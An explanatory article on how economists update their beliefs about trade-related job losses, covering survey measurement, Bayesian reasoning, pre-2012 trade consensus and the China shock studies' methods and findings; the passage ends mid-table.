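# How economists revise their views on jobs when the evidence changes: the China shock, earlier cases and AI

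## How to tell whether expert opinion has followed the evidence

Economists have argued for two centuries about what happens to workers who lose their jobs to imports or machines. Displacement is the loss of those particular jobs, whether or not total employment falls. Adjustment is how the workers and their towns regain employment and earnings. For decades most economists held that adjustment was fairly quick. The China shock was the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on workers in importing countries. Studies that circulated from about 2012 found that many places and workers had not recovered, and economists gave up part of their old view.

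Economists have faced tests similar to the China shock over the minimum wage, machinery and unemployment, computers and robots, and the inflation of 2021 to 2024. They now have to judge whether artificial intelligence (AI) is destroying jobs, and they could miss real losses or see losses that are not there. To judge their record, we need to know what they believed, how much new evidence should have changed their views, and whether their views did change.

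### Four beliefs inside one consensus

An expert consensus is a view that a large majority of specialists endorse when surveyed. One consensus can include four beliefs: the direction of an effect (do imports eliminate jobs?), its size, who bears it, and what policy should follow. Evidence can overturn one of these beliefs without overturning the others.

*Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) reports that about 95% of the American Economic Association (AEA) members who answered surveys in 1990, 2000, 2011 and 2020–21 agreed that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general welfare. That proposition concerns overall welfare and leaves open who loses from freer trade, so an economist could accept every finding about ruined factory towns and still give the same answer as before. The steady agreement is therefore poor evidence that the profession ignored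 the China shock.

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997), in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, report a 1996 survey that asked specialists at 40 leading American universities separately for their estimates of economic quantities, their values and their views on policy. Labour economists nearly agreed on how much unions raise wages, with a median estimate of 15% and the middle half of answers between 10% and 15%. Their average answer on whether to make unions easier to form was close to neutral. The wage estimate could not settle that question, because a larger effect means both more distortion of the labour market and more income for workers. Specialists in public finance agreed less about who bears the corporate income tax. Their median estimate of the share that falls on owners of capital was 40%, with the middle half of answers between 20% and 65%.

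Positions on policy followed values much more closely than they followed estimates. The survey was small, with replies from 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance specialists, but the result suggests that, in any such case, economists who keep recommending the same policy after new evidence arrives may have fully accepted that evidence.

### Natural experiments, and why a local loss is not a national total

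Ideally an economist would expose some towns to imports at random, shield others, and compare them. Such experiments on social questions are often unethical, impractical or both, as Science News' *Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel* (2021) explains. So researchers look for natural experiments, events that affect some people but not similar others. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage by more than neighbouring states did, and The Economist's *Economics sometimes changes its mind* credits that event with changing economists' minds about minimum wages. Pischke (2021) writes that a movement spread such methods through labour economics in the 1980s and 1990s and transformed its empirical work. He names David Card, Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and the late Alan Krueger as the movement's leading figures.

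In the simplest version, the researcher measures employment in both groups before and after the event, then subtracts one group's change from the other's. The result depends on the assumption that employment in the two groups would have moved together without the event. Nobody can observe that directly, though a researcher can check whether it moved together in earlier years.

Exposure (how far imports or a technology could affect a place, an industry or an occupation) often isn't random either. A town may buy more foreign goods because its factories were already failing. The researcher then needs an instrument, which is a source of variation in exposure unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, such as import growth that comes from changes inside the exporting country.

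Even a flawless comparison between more and less exposed groups measures only a relative effect, the difference between them. Suppose a country has two regions with a million jobs each, and a study finds that employment in the exposed region fell by four percentage points relative to the other. Total employment in the country could still have changed in quite different ways.

| What happened in the less exposed region | Exposed region | Less exposed region | Gap | National change in jobs |
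|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gained the jobs the exposed region lost | −2% | +2% | 4 points | 0 |
| Nothing changed | −4% | 0% | 4 points | −40,000 |
| It suffered as well, because spending fell everywhere | −7% | −3% | 4 points | −100,000 |

Subtracting the change in jobs in a less exposed region from the change in a more exposed one removes the effect of anything that hits both equally, such as cheaper goods, a change in interest rates or a general fall in demand. To estimate the national total from the difference, an economist has to add a model or an assumption about the less exposed region. Two economists can therefore fully trust the same study and still disagree about how many jobs the country lost. The same applies to studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI.

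### How far one study should move a belief

A good study that contradicts a settled view should shift it. By how much depends on how strong the view was and on how much better the result fits the alternative. Bayes's theorem gives the amount. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief held at 95% has odds of 19 to 1. In the odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, those odds change by a factor called the likelihood ratio:

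odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the view is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the view is false)

Suppose an economist is 95% sure that displaced workers soon find comparable jobs. A study then finds that they did not, a result five times as likely if her view is false as if it is true. Her odds of being right should fall from 19:1 to 19:5, or a probability of 79%. She has responded correctly to strong evidence against her view and still thinks she is probably right. A second, independent study of equal strength would lower the probability to 43%, and a third would lower it to 13%.

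Likelihood ratios multiply in this simple way only when the outcomes are probabilistically independent under each hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows. A second team that reuses the first team's data and method will probably get the same answer whichever view is true. If the chance of that is 90% when the old view is false and 75% when it is true, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and the economist's confidence in the old view falls from 79% to 76%.

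People are bad at making this allowance. In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many subjects counted overlapping reports as separate, so their beliefs swung too far. This mistake can exaggerate a fashionable new finding, and it may also have inflated the original 95% if the older studies behind it shared a period, data set or assumption.

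Slow revision can be reasonable, but not when an economist moves much less than the evidence warrants and can't explain why. Suppose she still reports 90% after three independent studies of the strength described above. Her odds have fallen from 19:1 to 9:1, a factor of about two, when the studies warranted a factor of 125. To defend that, she would have to argue that each result was only about 1.3 times as likely under the rival view as under her own, and she should be able to say what is wrong with the studies. Her defense would be weaker if she had accepted the same method when it gave answers she liked. No evidence can move a belief held at exactly 100%, but strong enough evidence will overcome any prior short of that.

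Economists may also be too confident to begin with. Fuchs and colleagues asked each respondent for a range that would contain the true value with 95% probability. On most questions, a large proportion of those ranges did not include even the group's average best estimate. Economists who start out overconfident will look stubborn later, even if they update correctly from that starting point.

The formula is also hard to apply because it requires the probability of the evidence if the view is false, which nobody can calculate until somebody has worked out a rival view in enough detail to make predictions. The Economist makes a similar point, that economists sometimes cling to a proposition against the facts because they have nothing better to replace it with. The existence of a rival theory is not enough to change their views, either. The theory of monopsony, in which employers have the power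 to hold wages down, had existed for at least 60 years before mainstream economists accepted it for many low-wage labour markets.

### The recognition lag and its four dates

The recognition lag is the time from the start of an effect to its acceptance by most surveyed experts. To locate the delay, it helps to record when the effect begins, when the first credible estimate appears, when surveyed opinion changes and when official advice changes. The lag ends when surveyed opinion changes, even though advice from finance ministries, central banks and international bodies may change years later or, occasionally, earlier.

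Expert opinion can lag behind events because evidence arrives late or because economists are slow to respond to it. Chinese exports surged from the 1990s and the main studies circulated from about 2012, so economists went well over a decade without those estimates. Critics can fault the data, methods and lack of curiosity that kept economists from looking sooner. Bayes's theorem applies to the second delay, between a credible estimate and a shift in opinion, and that is the delay for which economists might fairly be called stubborn.

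How quickly officials act on research they accept depends a good deal on how hard the policy is to carry out. *How Research Affects Policy* describes experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs when they learned them. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made them 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Compensating a region for lost industry is more expensive and complicated than sending letters, so this result gives little reason to expect officials to do it quickly, even if they accept the research.

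Any measure of how quickly economists recognise an effect should be paired with a count of false alarms. Economists who always changed their minds as soon as a first study appeared would recognise real effects almost at once, but they would also announce many that did not exist. This matters more than usual with AI, because its effect on jobs may not have begun.

### How surveys measure opinion, and how they mislead

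To date a shift in opinion, one needs answers to the same question from before and after it. The longest series is the survey of AEA members, with rounds in 1976, 1990, 2000, 2011 and 2020–21. Comparisons usually start in 1990, because the first round drew its sample differently. The rounds are about a decade apart, so the series can show only roughly when opinion changed. The share agreeing that a large trade deficit harms the economy was 67% in 1990, 51% in 2000, 63% in 2011 and 35% in 2020–21. Either economists' opinion changed direction twice, or some of the movement comes from differences in who replied to each round.

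The mix of respondents changed between rounds. The 2000 round had 298 respondents and the latest had 1,422. The early rounds went out by post, while the latest went online to about 8,100 members who had said they were willing to take part in research. Roughly 22% of them answered. Business economists made up 21% of respondents in 2000 and 13% two decades later. Since each round reaches different people, the average can shift without anyone changing their mind. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, raise the possibility that older economists retire with their views intact and younger ones replace them.

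The answer scale can also make economists seem to agree more than they do. Respondents may agree, agree with a proviso, or disagree, and the headline figure usually adds the first two together. In 1990 the replies on trade deficits split almost evenly, with 30% agreeing, 37% agreeing with a proviso and 33% disagreeing. Adding the first two gave 67% "general agreement", just enough to pass one of the survey's tests for consensus.

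A stricter test uses entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread across the options. It ranges from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when the three options draw equal shares. A score of 0.80 or less counts as consensus, so a split of 70, 15 and 15 percent qualifies, while one of 65, 20 and 15 percent narrowly misses. The survey's *Online appendix A* describes such thresholds as somewhat arbitrary, though consistent.

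Adding the two kinds of agreement can also hide changes in opinion. On tariffs, unqualified agreement fell from 78% in 1990 to 69% in 2020–21 while agreement with a proviso rose from 18% to 25%, so the combined figure stayed at 95%. The survey does not record what the provisos were, and they might concern displaced workers, national security or something else.

The Clark Center panel's votes give much more precise dates for changes in expert opinion. The University of Chicago has polled this group of prominent economists since 2011 and publishes each vote by name. Members choose among five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or give no opinion, and rate their confidence from one to ten. For example, one member's Clark Center page shows that they answered "uncertain" with confidence 2 when asked whether matching other countries' trade barriers would substantially cut the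 US trade deficit, while the panel median was "disagree" with confidence 5. The names let a reader check whether a particular economist changed their answer, which is impossible with the anonymous AEA surveys.

The panel also publishes results weighted by confidence, which need careful reading because a few confident members can shift them. If one economist strongly agrees at confidence 9 and two are uncertain at confidence 3, agreement is 33% by headcount and 60% by weight. In an analysis of 7,024 panel votes, pstblog (2016) found that members who chose the "strongly" options also tended to report higher confidence.

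Economists' confidence in their answers partly reflects their knowledge. Gordon and Dahl found that confidence was higher among specialists in the subject and on questions with a large literature. But in their data, economists with doctorates from Chicago also rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those from Berkeley, other things equal, and men rated theirs slightly higher than women. The later analysis on pstblog found less evidence of either difference.

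The level of agreement also depends on how undecided answers are counted. Gordon and Dahl reported that only 6% of answers contradicted the panel's majority, but they did not count "uncertain" or "no opinion" as dissent, and those made up about a quarter of all answers. The Economics Observatory, a website that explains economic research to the public, compared the panel with ordinary Americans and found that 96% of the economists agreed that AI would substantially raise growth, but that figure excludes the 54% who gave no opinion either way.

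At the time of that comparison, the panel had 41 members, six of them women. Their average age was 61, and their posts and doctorates were from a handful of elite departments. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects to treating agreement among 41 hand-picked people as agreement across the profession, and cites a survey of economics professors in which Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers. The objection is fair for claims about the whole profession, but a small elite group is arguably the right one to watch for how leading researchers respond to research.

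Poor wording distorts survey results as much as poor sampling does. Since September 2022, the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has used "substantial" for an effect large enough to matter and "measurable" for one whose direction is clear but whose size experts might dispute. These definitions help, but a statement that AI will cause a "substantial" rise in unemployment still combines direction with size, so a member who expects a small rise should disagree with it.

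The wording of the question also differs between surveys. The Clark Center asked its European panel about the "adoption" of AI and unemployment in the US and Western Europe, and its American panel about the "use" of AI and unemployment in advanced countries. A difference between the two results could come from the panels or from the wording.

Forecasting surveys avoid some of this because people can eventually compare the answers with what happened. In February 2026, 45% of respondents to the National Association for Business Economics' *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) expected the next US downturn no earlier than the second half of 2027. Anyone can check that forecast later, provided the definition of a downturn stays fixed. However, most respondents are not the academics who produce the research, and an accurate unemployment forecast doesn't show that the forecaster understood what caused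 the job losses.

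## What economists believed about trade and workers before 2012

By about 2000, economists who studied trade and wages largely agreed that trade had done little to reduce manufacturing employment or widen inequality in rich countries. They thought workers who lost jobs to imports could easily move to other regions. They also expected any harm to fall on low-skilled workers nationwide, because people with the same skills would earn about the same wage in every region. On this view, trade might lower some wages nationally but would not leave particular towns short of work.

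Autor, Dorn and Hanson summarise the consensus this way in *The China Shock* (2016). Their own research did much to overturn that consensus, so they might exaggerate it in hindsight, but they cite economists who were still defending these views in 2013 and 2014.

### Why trade theory predicts losers

Standard theory always allowed that trade could make some people worse off. In 1941 Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson showed that when trade lowers the price of goods made mostly by unskilled workers, it can lower those workers' real wages.

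Suppose a rich country makes aircraft and clothing. Skilled workers' pay makes up 60% of the cost of an aircraft and 20% of the cost of clothing, and unskilled workers' pay makes up the rest. Imports push the price of clothing down by 10%, but the price of aircraft doesn't change. Clothing factories shrink and lay off many unskilled workers and few skilled ones. Aircraft makers will hire that mix of workers only if unskilled wages fall.

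Competition keeps each price equal to cost, so wages must change until clothing costs 10% less to make and aircraft cost the same as before. Unskilled wages must therefore fall by about 15% and skilled wages rise by about 10%. (Skilled wages are 60% of the cost of aircraft and unskilled wages are 40%, so the two changes cancel out.) An unskilled worker is then worse off even if she spends her whole wage on clothing, because her pay has fallen by more than the price of clothing.

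The theory does not imply that this loss is temporary. Paul Krugman and Maurice Obstfeld wrote in their undergraduate textbook that trade tends to hurt low-skilled Americans "not just temporarily, but on a sustained basis", a passage Autor quotes in IZA World of Labor's *Trade and labor markets*. Autor adds that economists often argued in policy debates, though not in textbooks, that trade makes some people better off and nobody worse off. The theory supports only the weaker claim that the winners gain more than the losers lose and so could compensate them.

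The theory also assumes that workers move freely between industries and that everyone who wants a job has one. In the example, a cleaner who has never worked in clothing loses as much as a sewing-machine operator, and neither becomes unemployed. Economists who relied on the theory were therefore prepared for low-skilled wages to fall across the country, but not for a town's factory to close with nothing to replace it.

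### Why the losses looked small

For decades after the Second World War, most trade was between countries with similar wages. In NPR Planet Money's *Why economists got free trade with China so wrong*, Autor gave the example of Americans selling jet engines to France and the French selling them Champagne. Economists had little experience of a large expansion of trade with much poorer countries.

When American wage inequality rose in the 1980s, economists investigated whether imports were to blame. One common method was to estimate the factor content of trade, meaning the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour needed to make a country's imports and exports. Researchers treated the labour needed to make imports as an addition to the domestic labour force, then estimated how far the extra supply would lower wages. For example, if trade in effect adds 4% to the supply of unskilled relative to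 skilled labour, and each 2% of extra supply lowers the relative wage of unskilled workers by 1%, then trade has lowered that wage by about 2%. This method necessarily produces a small estimate when imports from poor countries are small.

Krugman lists the best-known estimates of how much trade with developing countries had raised the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages in *Trade and Wages, Reconsidered* (2008). His own and Robert Lawrence's were 3 percentage points, George Borjas, Richard Freeman and Lawrence Katz's was 1.4, and William Cline's was 7. Krugman's figure was perhaps a tenth of the widening of the pay gap in the 1980s, according to a column in The Economist excerpted in *Krugman's conundrum* (2008).

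Autor and colleagues describe other evidence that also seemed to show trade was not to blame. Manufacturing's share of American employment had been falling since 1944, long before poor countries exported much. Trade had grown fastest relative to the size of rich countries' economies in the 1970s, but low-skilled wages fell mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s. Manufacturers were also hiring a larger proportion of skilled workers, even though skilled workers had become more expensive. In the clothing and aircraft example they would hire a smaller proportion, so new technology looked like a better explanation than trade.

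Krugman (1995), in *Growing World Trade*, wrote that many journalists, businessmen and policy intellectuals believed globalisation had changed everything, while many international economists thought this view considerably exaggerated. The economists were probably right about the period they had studied. But the data behind the four estimates ended between 1992 and 1995, and Chinese manufactured exports to the United States kept growing, from 0.24% of American GDP in 1990 to 2.13% in 2006.

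### How states recovered from job losses

Economists had good evidence for their belief that displaced workers could move elsewhere. Blanchard and Katz (1992), in *Regional Evolutions*, began with Massachusetts, where unemployment rose from 3.2% in 1987 to 9.0% in 1991, and asked how American states usually recover from such a slump. They used data from 1978 to 1990 for all the states and the District of Columbia to estimate what followed when a state's employment unexpectedly fell by 1% relative to national employment.

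For every 100 jobs a state lost in the first year, about 30 more people were unemployed and 5 had left the labour force. Blanchard and Katz attributed the other 65 to net migration out of the state. Employment kept falling for four years, until it was 2% lower than it would otherwise have been, and then settled at about 1.3% lower. In the typical state, unemployment and labour force participation still returned to normal within about five to seven years, because people left or stopped arriving rather than because new employers replaced the old ones.

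This evidence was only partly reassuring. Blanchard and Katz inferred migration from the jobs they could not otherwise account for, and when they used a household survey instead of employers' records, the first-year migration figure fell from 65 to 40. They also studied whole states, and a town can stay depressed while its state's average recovers. Timothy Bartik had used data on metropolitan areas and found that a loss of jobs raised unemployment slightly but permanently. In a footnote, Blanchard and Katz called this implausible because states where employment had grown slowly for decades did not have clearly higher unemployment.

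In another footnote, they acknowledged that a state's participation rate can recover even if some of its displaced workers never work again. Suppose a man of 58 loses his job and retires early. After seven years, his job loss no longer lowers the state's participation rate, because he would have retired by then anyway, but he has still lost several years of pay.

### What happened to the workers themselves

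To find out what happened to displaced workers, researchers had to follow individuals. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), published in the American Economic Review in 1993, used tax and employer records to follow 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. The study compared people who had spent at least six years with a firm, and then left when its workforce shrank by 30% or more, with similar workers who kept their jobs.

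*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), by the same three economists, describes workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981. The calculation is simple for these workers.

| Average annual earnings (1987 dollars) | Displaced in late 1981 | Kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The gap grew by about $5,200 a year, which is the estimated cost of losing the job. Comparing only the displaced workers' own pay before and after would have put the loss at $2,100, because it would have left out the raises they could have expected.

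Six years later, the displaced workers across the whole sample were still earning about 25% less than expected, with little sign of recovery after the third year. Those who left manufacturing lost 38%, while those who found another manufacturing job lost about 20%. Losses were larger around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was high, than around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that even if the whole state had been as prosperous as Philadelphia, the average loss would have been only 30% smaller.

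The 25% figure does not describe a typical layoff. Workers with this much seniority made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationally, and Pennsylvania had a severe recession. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (2010) found smaller losses in Connecticut, of more than 30% at first and up to 15% after six years. On the other hand, the Pennsylvania study, the best on displaced workers, left out about a quarter of them because they never again appeared in the state's earnings records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others were probably out of work. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. Those who may never have worked again would matter a great deal in the later research on China.

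### Why trade economists kept the same advice

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan did not think their results counted against free trade. In their 1993 article on high-seniority workers, they wrote that trade liberalisation is "almost certainly good for the country as a whole", and offered their estimates as a guide to what its losers might be owed. Their workers had lost jobs for many reasons, including recession and new technology. An economist could accept the results and still see such losses as a consequence of any changing economy, especially since earlier research had found that trade accounted for only a small part of the change in wages.

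The national total also looked modest. The three economists estimated that about 350,000 high-seniority workers lost their jobs each year in the early 1980s. If each of them lost $5,200 a year, one year's layoffs from all causes would have cost them about $1.8 billion annually. This figure is crude because it leaves out less senior workers and the continuing losses from other years' layoffs, but it may help explain why economists could think that the gains from trade were much larger.

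Those are reasonable grounds for continuing to recommend free trade, but not for continuing to believe that displaced workers soon recover, which the Pennsylvania results directly contradicted. Economists could have kept their advice on tariffs and argued much harder for compensation. But the usual trade models assumed that workers lost nothing when they changed jobs, so evidence of such losses had no obvious place in them.

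Some economists argued that trade's costs were larger than most of the profession thought. *Globalization and American Wages*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, challenged the popular account that trade has huge but diffuse benefits and small but concentrated costs. Josh Bivens updated Krugman's 1995 model with newer, larger import figures and concluded that trade now had a much bigger effect on inequality.

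### Krugman's second look

Krugman reconsidered the question in a 2008 paper, which he introduced as "the manifestation of a guilty conscience", according to *Krugman's conundrum*. American imports of manufactures from developing countries had roughly doubled as a share of GDP since the studies of the 1990s, and by then came from poorer countries. In 1990 factory workers in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, then the main exporters, earned about 25% as much as Americans. In 2005 Chinese factory workers earned about 3% as much.

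This should have had a much larger effect on wages, but factor-content calculations showed hardly any increase. Much of the growth in imports was in computers and electronics, which American statistics classed as the most skill-intensive manufacturing industry, so Chinese imports appeared to compete with highly skilled American workers.

Krugman argued that this was largely an illusion. Chinese factories mostly assembled components made elsewhere, and assembly and testing accounted for less than 3% of the input cost of an iPod. The statistics combined assembly with chip design, which obscured the competition unskilled workers faced. In his numerical example, a rich country starts sending assembly work abroad. Its imports rise from 13.6% to 53.5% of GDP, and the loss in unskilled workers' real wages grows from 11.8% to 13.6%. So the effect of trade could be substantial, but scaling it up in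 line with imports, as Bivens did, would probably overstate it.

Krugman thought that trade had probably increased inequality, but that nobody could tell from the available data how large the effect was. He still opposed protection, because he thought poor countries needed access to export markets and compensating the losers was better than restricting trade.

The paper is an example of an economist changing his mind about the size of an effect before anyone had measured it well. But he still looked for the damage in the national wages of unskilled workers. His model left out local labour markets and unemployment, as he later acknowledged.

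### Forecasts of China's rise

Hardly anyone foresaw how much China would export. Autor and colleagues recall that in 1989 the Wall Street Journal predicted that Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe would be economic leaders over the next 25 years and that China would lag behind. That was a sensible guess just after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, when economic reform had stalled.

Official forecasters had more information when China was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization, which it did in 2001, but they concentrated on tariffs. The United States already charged Chinese goods its normal low tariffs, subject to yearly renewal, so China had to make most of the tariff cuts. In 1999 the US International Trade Commission predicted that China's entry would have small effects on the American economy as a whole.

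Tariffs were a poor guide to how much trade would grow. Between 1990 and 2006, China's economy tripled relative to America's, but its manufactured exports to the United States grew almost ninefold relative to American GDP. Krugman could find no single policy change that explained why exports grew so much faster, and suggested that cheaper communication and shipping had allowed firms to split production between countries.

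### The baseline votes

Two early polls of the Clark Center panel show what leading economists thought at about the time the China research appeared. One asked whether the long-run gains from freer trade are much larger than any effects on employment. In comments published by the Kent Clark Center, Richard Schmalensee of MIT wrote that if the statement was wrong, "almost all of economics is wrong". Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale agreed that this was the general message of trade theory but asked how long the long run is. Daron Acemoglu of MIT thought economists often understated the short-term costs to employment, though he expected the benefits to be larger.

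The other poll, the Kent Clark Center's *China-US Trade*, put two statements to the panel.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with China makes most Americans better off, for example through cheaper goods | 18 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| It makes some Americans who produce competing goods, such as clothing and furniture, worse off | 13 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

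The poll is undated but probably comes from 2012. Not all the answers predate the new evidence, because Autor cites in his comment the study of local labour markets he had written with Dorn and Hanson. He still agreed with the first statement.

These economists knew that trade with China hurt some workers. To the extent that they shared the consensus of 2000, they were wrong about how large the losses were, how long they lasted and where they fell. The poll didn't cover any of these, so a panelist could agree with the second statement whether they expected a furniture worker to be out of a job for six months or never to recover. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford, the only one who answered "uncertain", said that it depended partly on what it cost such workers to adjust to new jobs. Anil Kashyap of Chicago agreed that some workers lost, but with a confidence of 1, the lowest possible, and commented,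 "Over the medium run there should be some adjustment".

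## What the China shock studies measured and found

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured how badly trade with China hurt American workers, and where, which the Clark Center poll had not covered. Yearly American imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 prices, while exports to China reached only $57 billion. Over roughly the same period, the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by a third, from 12.6% to 8.4%.

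Those two national trends prove little by themselves, because a whole country provides only one observation a year, and technology, interest rates and consumer demand change too. So the three economists divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work, and compared how the zones changed from 1990 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2007.

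If displaced workers had moved readily to other regions, as the older consensus held, the damage would have spread thinly across the country, and this comparison would have shown little difference between zones full of furniture factories and the rest.

### Import exposure per worker

To compare zones, Autor and his co-authors needed a number for how much Chinese competition each one faced. Without the subscripts for country and period, their formula is:

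ΔIPWᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Lᵢ)

- i is a commuting zone and j is an industry.
- Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in zone i who work in industry j at the start of the period.
- Lⱼ is the number who work in that industry nationwide.
- ΔMⱼ is the growth over the period in American imports from China of the goods that industry j makes.
- Lᵢ is the zone's total employment, in all industries.
- Σⱼ means adding up the results for all 397 manufacturing industries.
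- ΔIPWᵢ is the zone's exposure, the growth in Chinese imports per worker, in dollars.

The formula assigns a zone with 1% of the country's furniture jobs 1% of the growth in furniture imports. It then adds up these amounts for every industry and divides the total by the number of workers in the zone.

Two made-up towns each have 50,000 workers, 10,000 of them in factories. Furniture makers employ 500,000 people nationwide, and furniture imports from China grow by $13 billion. Food processors employ a million, and imports of processed food from China grow by $1 billion.

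| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture workers | 3,000 (0.6% of the national total) | 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Food workers | 7,000 (0.7%) | 9,000 (0.9%) |
| Share of furniture import growth | $78 million | $26 million |
| Share of food import growth | $7 million | $9 million |
| Total | $85 million | $35 million |
| Exposure per worker | $1,700 | $700 |

The towns have equally large manufacturing sectors, but Town A's exposure is $1,000 higher because it makes more furniture. In the real data, too, the size of a zone's manufacturing sector explained less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. The main estimates adjust for that size, so they compare zones that depended equally on manufacturing but made different things.

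Exposure is a proxy. Chinese sofas are sold in shops all over the country, and the formula estimates how much of the new competition falls on Town A's factories. Among large cities, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed in both periods, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least. From 2000 to 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile had about $1,000 more exposure per worker than a zone at the 25th, the same gap as between the two towns.

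### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Most trade booms are poor natural experiments because the importing country helps to cause them. In their 2016 review, Autor and colleagues cite the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 as an example. Multinational companies that had already invested heavily in Mexico lobbied Congress to approve the treaty, so the treaty was partly a result of the investment it was meant to encourage.

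China's boom had mostly internal causes. Under Mao, its rank in income per head fell from 59th in the world in 1952 to 134th in 1978, which left a lot of room to catch up once reformers let foreign firms in. Its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 2.3% in 1991 to 18.8% in 2013.

American demand could still distort the comparison. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports rise and so does employment in American furniture factories. An economist who simply compared imports with jobs would then underestimate the harm from Chinese competition.

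Autor, Dorn and Hanson dealt with this by using the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland) as an instrument. If all of them also began buying far more Chinese furniture, the cause was probably that the furniture had become cheaper or better, not that American taste had changed. The instrument's formula is the same as before, except that ΔMⱼ is the growth in those eight countries' imports from China and the employment figures are ten years older. Older figures help because firms that expected Chinese competition might already have cut jobs by the start of the period.

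The estimate then has two steps. The first uses the instrument to predict each zone's exposure to American imports from China, and the second measures how employment changed with predicted exposure alone. Without the instrument, an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker was associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, compared with 0.60 points when the instrument was used. About a quarter of the difference between the two estimates came from using the older employment figures, and Autor and colleagues attribute the rest to removing the effect of American demand.

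The method assumes that the rich countries did not share some other cause of rising imports, such as a housing boom or automation of the same industries. Leaving out steel, glass and cement, which a housing boom would affect, barely changed the result (0.57 points). Leaving out computers raised it to 0.68, and leaving out clothing, footwear and textiles lowered it to 0.51.

Another check used data from the 1970s and 1980s, before Chinese imports mattered. If the exposed zones had simply been in long-term decline, they would already have been losing factory jobs faster than other zones. In the 1970s they did better than the others, and in the 1980s the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. That makes long-term decline an unlikely explanation, although these checks might not have detected the effect of a new technology that hit the same industries in the same years as Chinese imports.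 Other economists later disputed both the method and the size of the effect.

### What happened in exposed places

The main estimates are for each additional $1,000 of exposure per worker over ten years, relative to less exposed zones.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Employed in manufacturing, share of working-age people | −0.60 points |
| Employed elsewhere | −0.18 points |
| Unemployed | +0.22 points |
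| Neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly earnings of those employed | −0.76% |

Suppose that towns A and B each have 70,000 people of working age. After ten years, Town A would have lost about 420 more factory jobs than Town B, and about 120 more jobs of other kinds, although the second number is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Of the roughly 540 additional people without work, about 155 would be looking for a job. The unemployment rate would leave out the rest, because it counts only people who are looking.

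Jobs outside manufacturing did not grow to absorb the 420 factory workers, and the working-age population hardly changed. On the older view, the workers should have found other local jobs or moved away. The population estimate is imprecise, so some people may have left. But Autor and his co-authors argue that they would have seen it in their data if as many people had left as had stopped working.

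The employment rate of people who had never been to college fell by 1.11 percentage points for each $1,000 of exposure, compared with 0.42 points for those who had. Both groups lost factory jobs at about the same rate, but people without college also lost jobs outside manufacturing, perhaps because laid-off workers and struggling firms spent less on building, transport and shopping.

Average wages fell by 0.76% outside manufacturing but did not fall within it, so earlier researchers who looked for harm in factory workers' pay would have missed the decline. Average factory pay may have held up because factories laid off their lowest-paid workers first, which raised the average for those who remained. Displaced workers looking for jobs in shops and restaurants would also have pushed down wages there, just as those businesses were losing customers.

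For each $1,000 of exposure, annual wage and salary income fell by $549 per working-age adult. Government payments rose by about $58 per resident, far too little to make up the loss. Only 23 cents of the $58 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Disability insurance contributed $8.40, more than thirty times as much. The authors estimate that about one in ten people who lost work because of imports ended up on disability benefits, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

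### What happened to the workers

A study of places does not follow individuals, so it may not show whether a zone's average wage fell because everyone earned less or because well-paid people left and poorly paid people arrived. Autor, Dorn and colleagues therefore followed workers through Social Security records in *Trade Adjustment* (2014). Their main sample was 508,129 people who had worked steadily from 1988 to 1991. They classified workers by their industry at the start and added up each person's earnings from any source from 1992 to 2007. The instrument was again Chinese exports to other rich countries.

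Over 16 years, a manufacturing worker whose industry was at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports earned less than one whose industry was at the 25th percentile, by a total of 46% of one year's starting pay. The average loss was not large, at about 3% of starting pay per year. But that average includes everyone who started in the industry, many of whom never lost a job, and it doesn't show the large difference between low-paid and high-paid workers.

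| Pay in 1988–91, compared with others of the same age | Earned at the original employer | Earned at other manufacturers | Earned elsewhere | Total |
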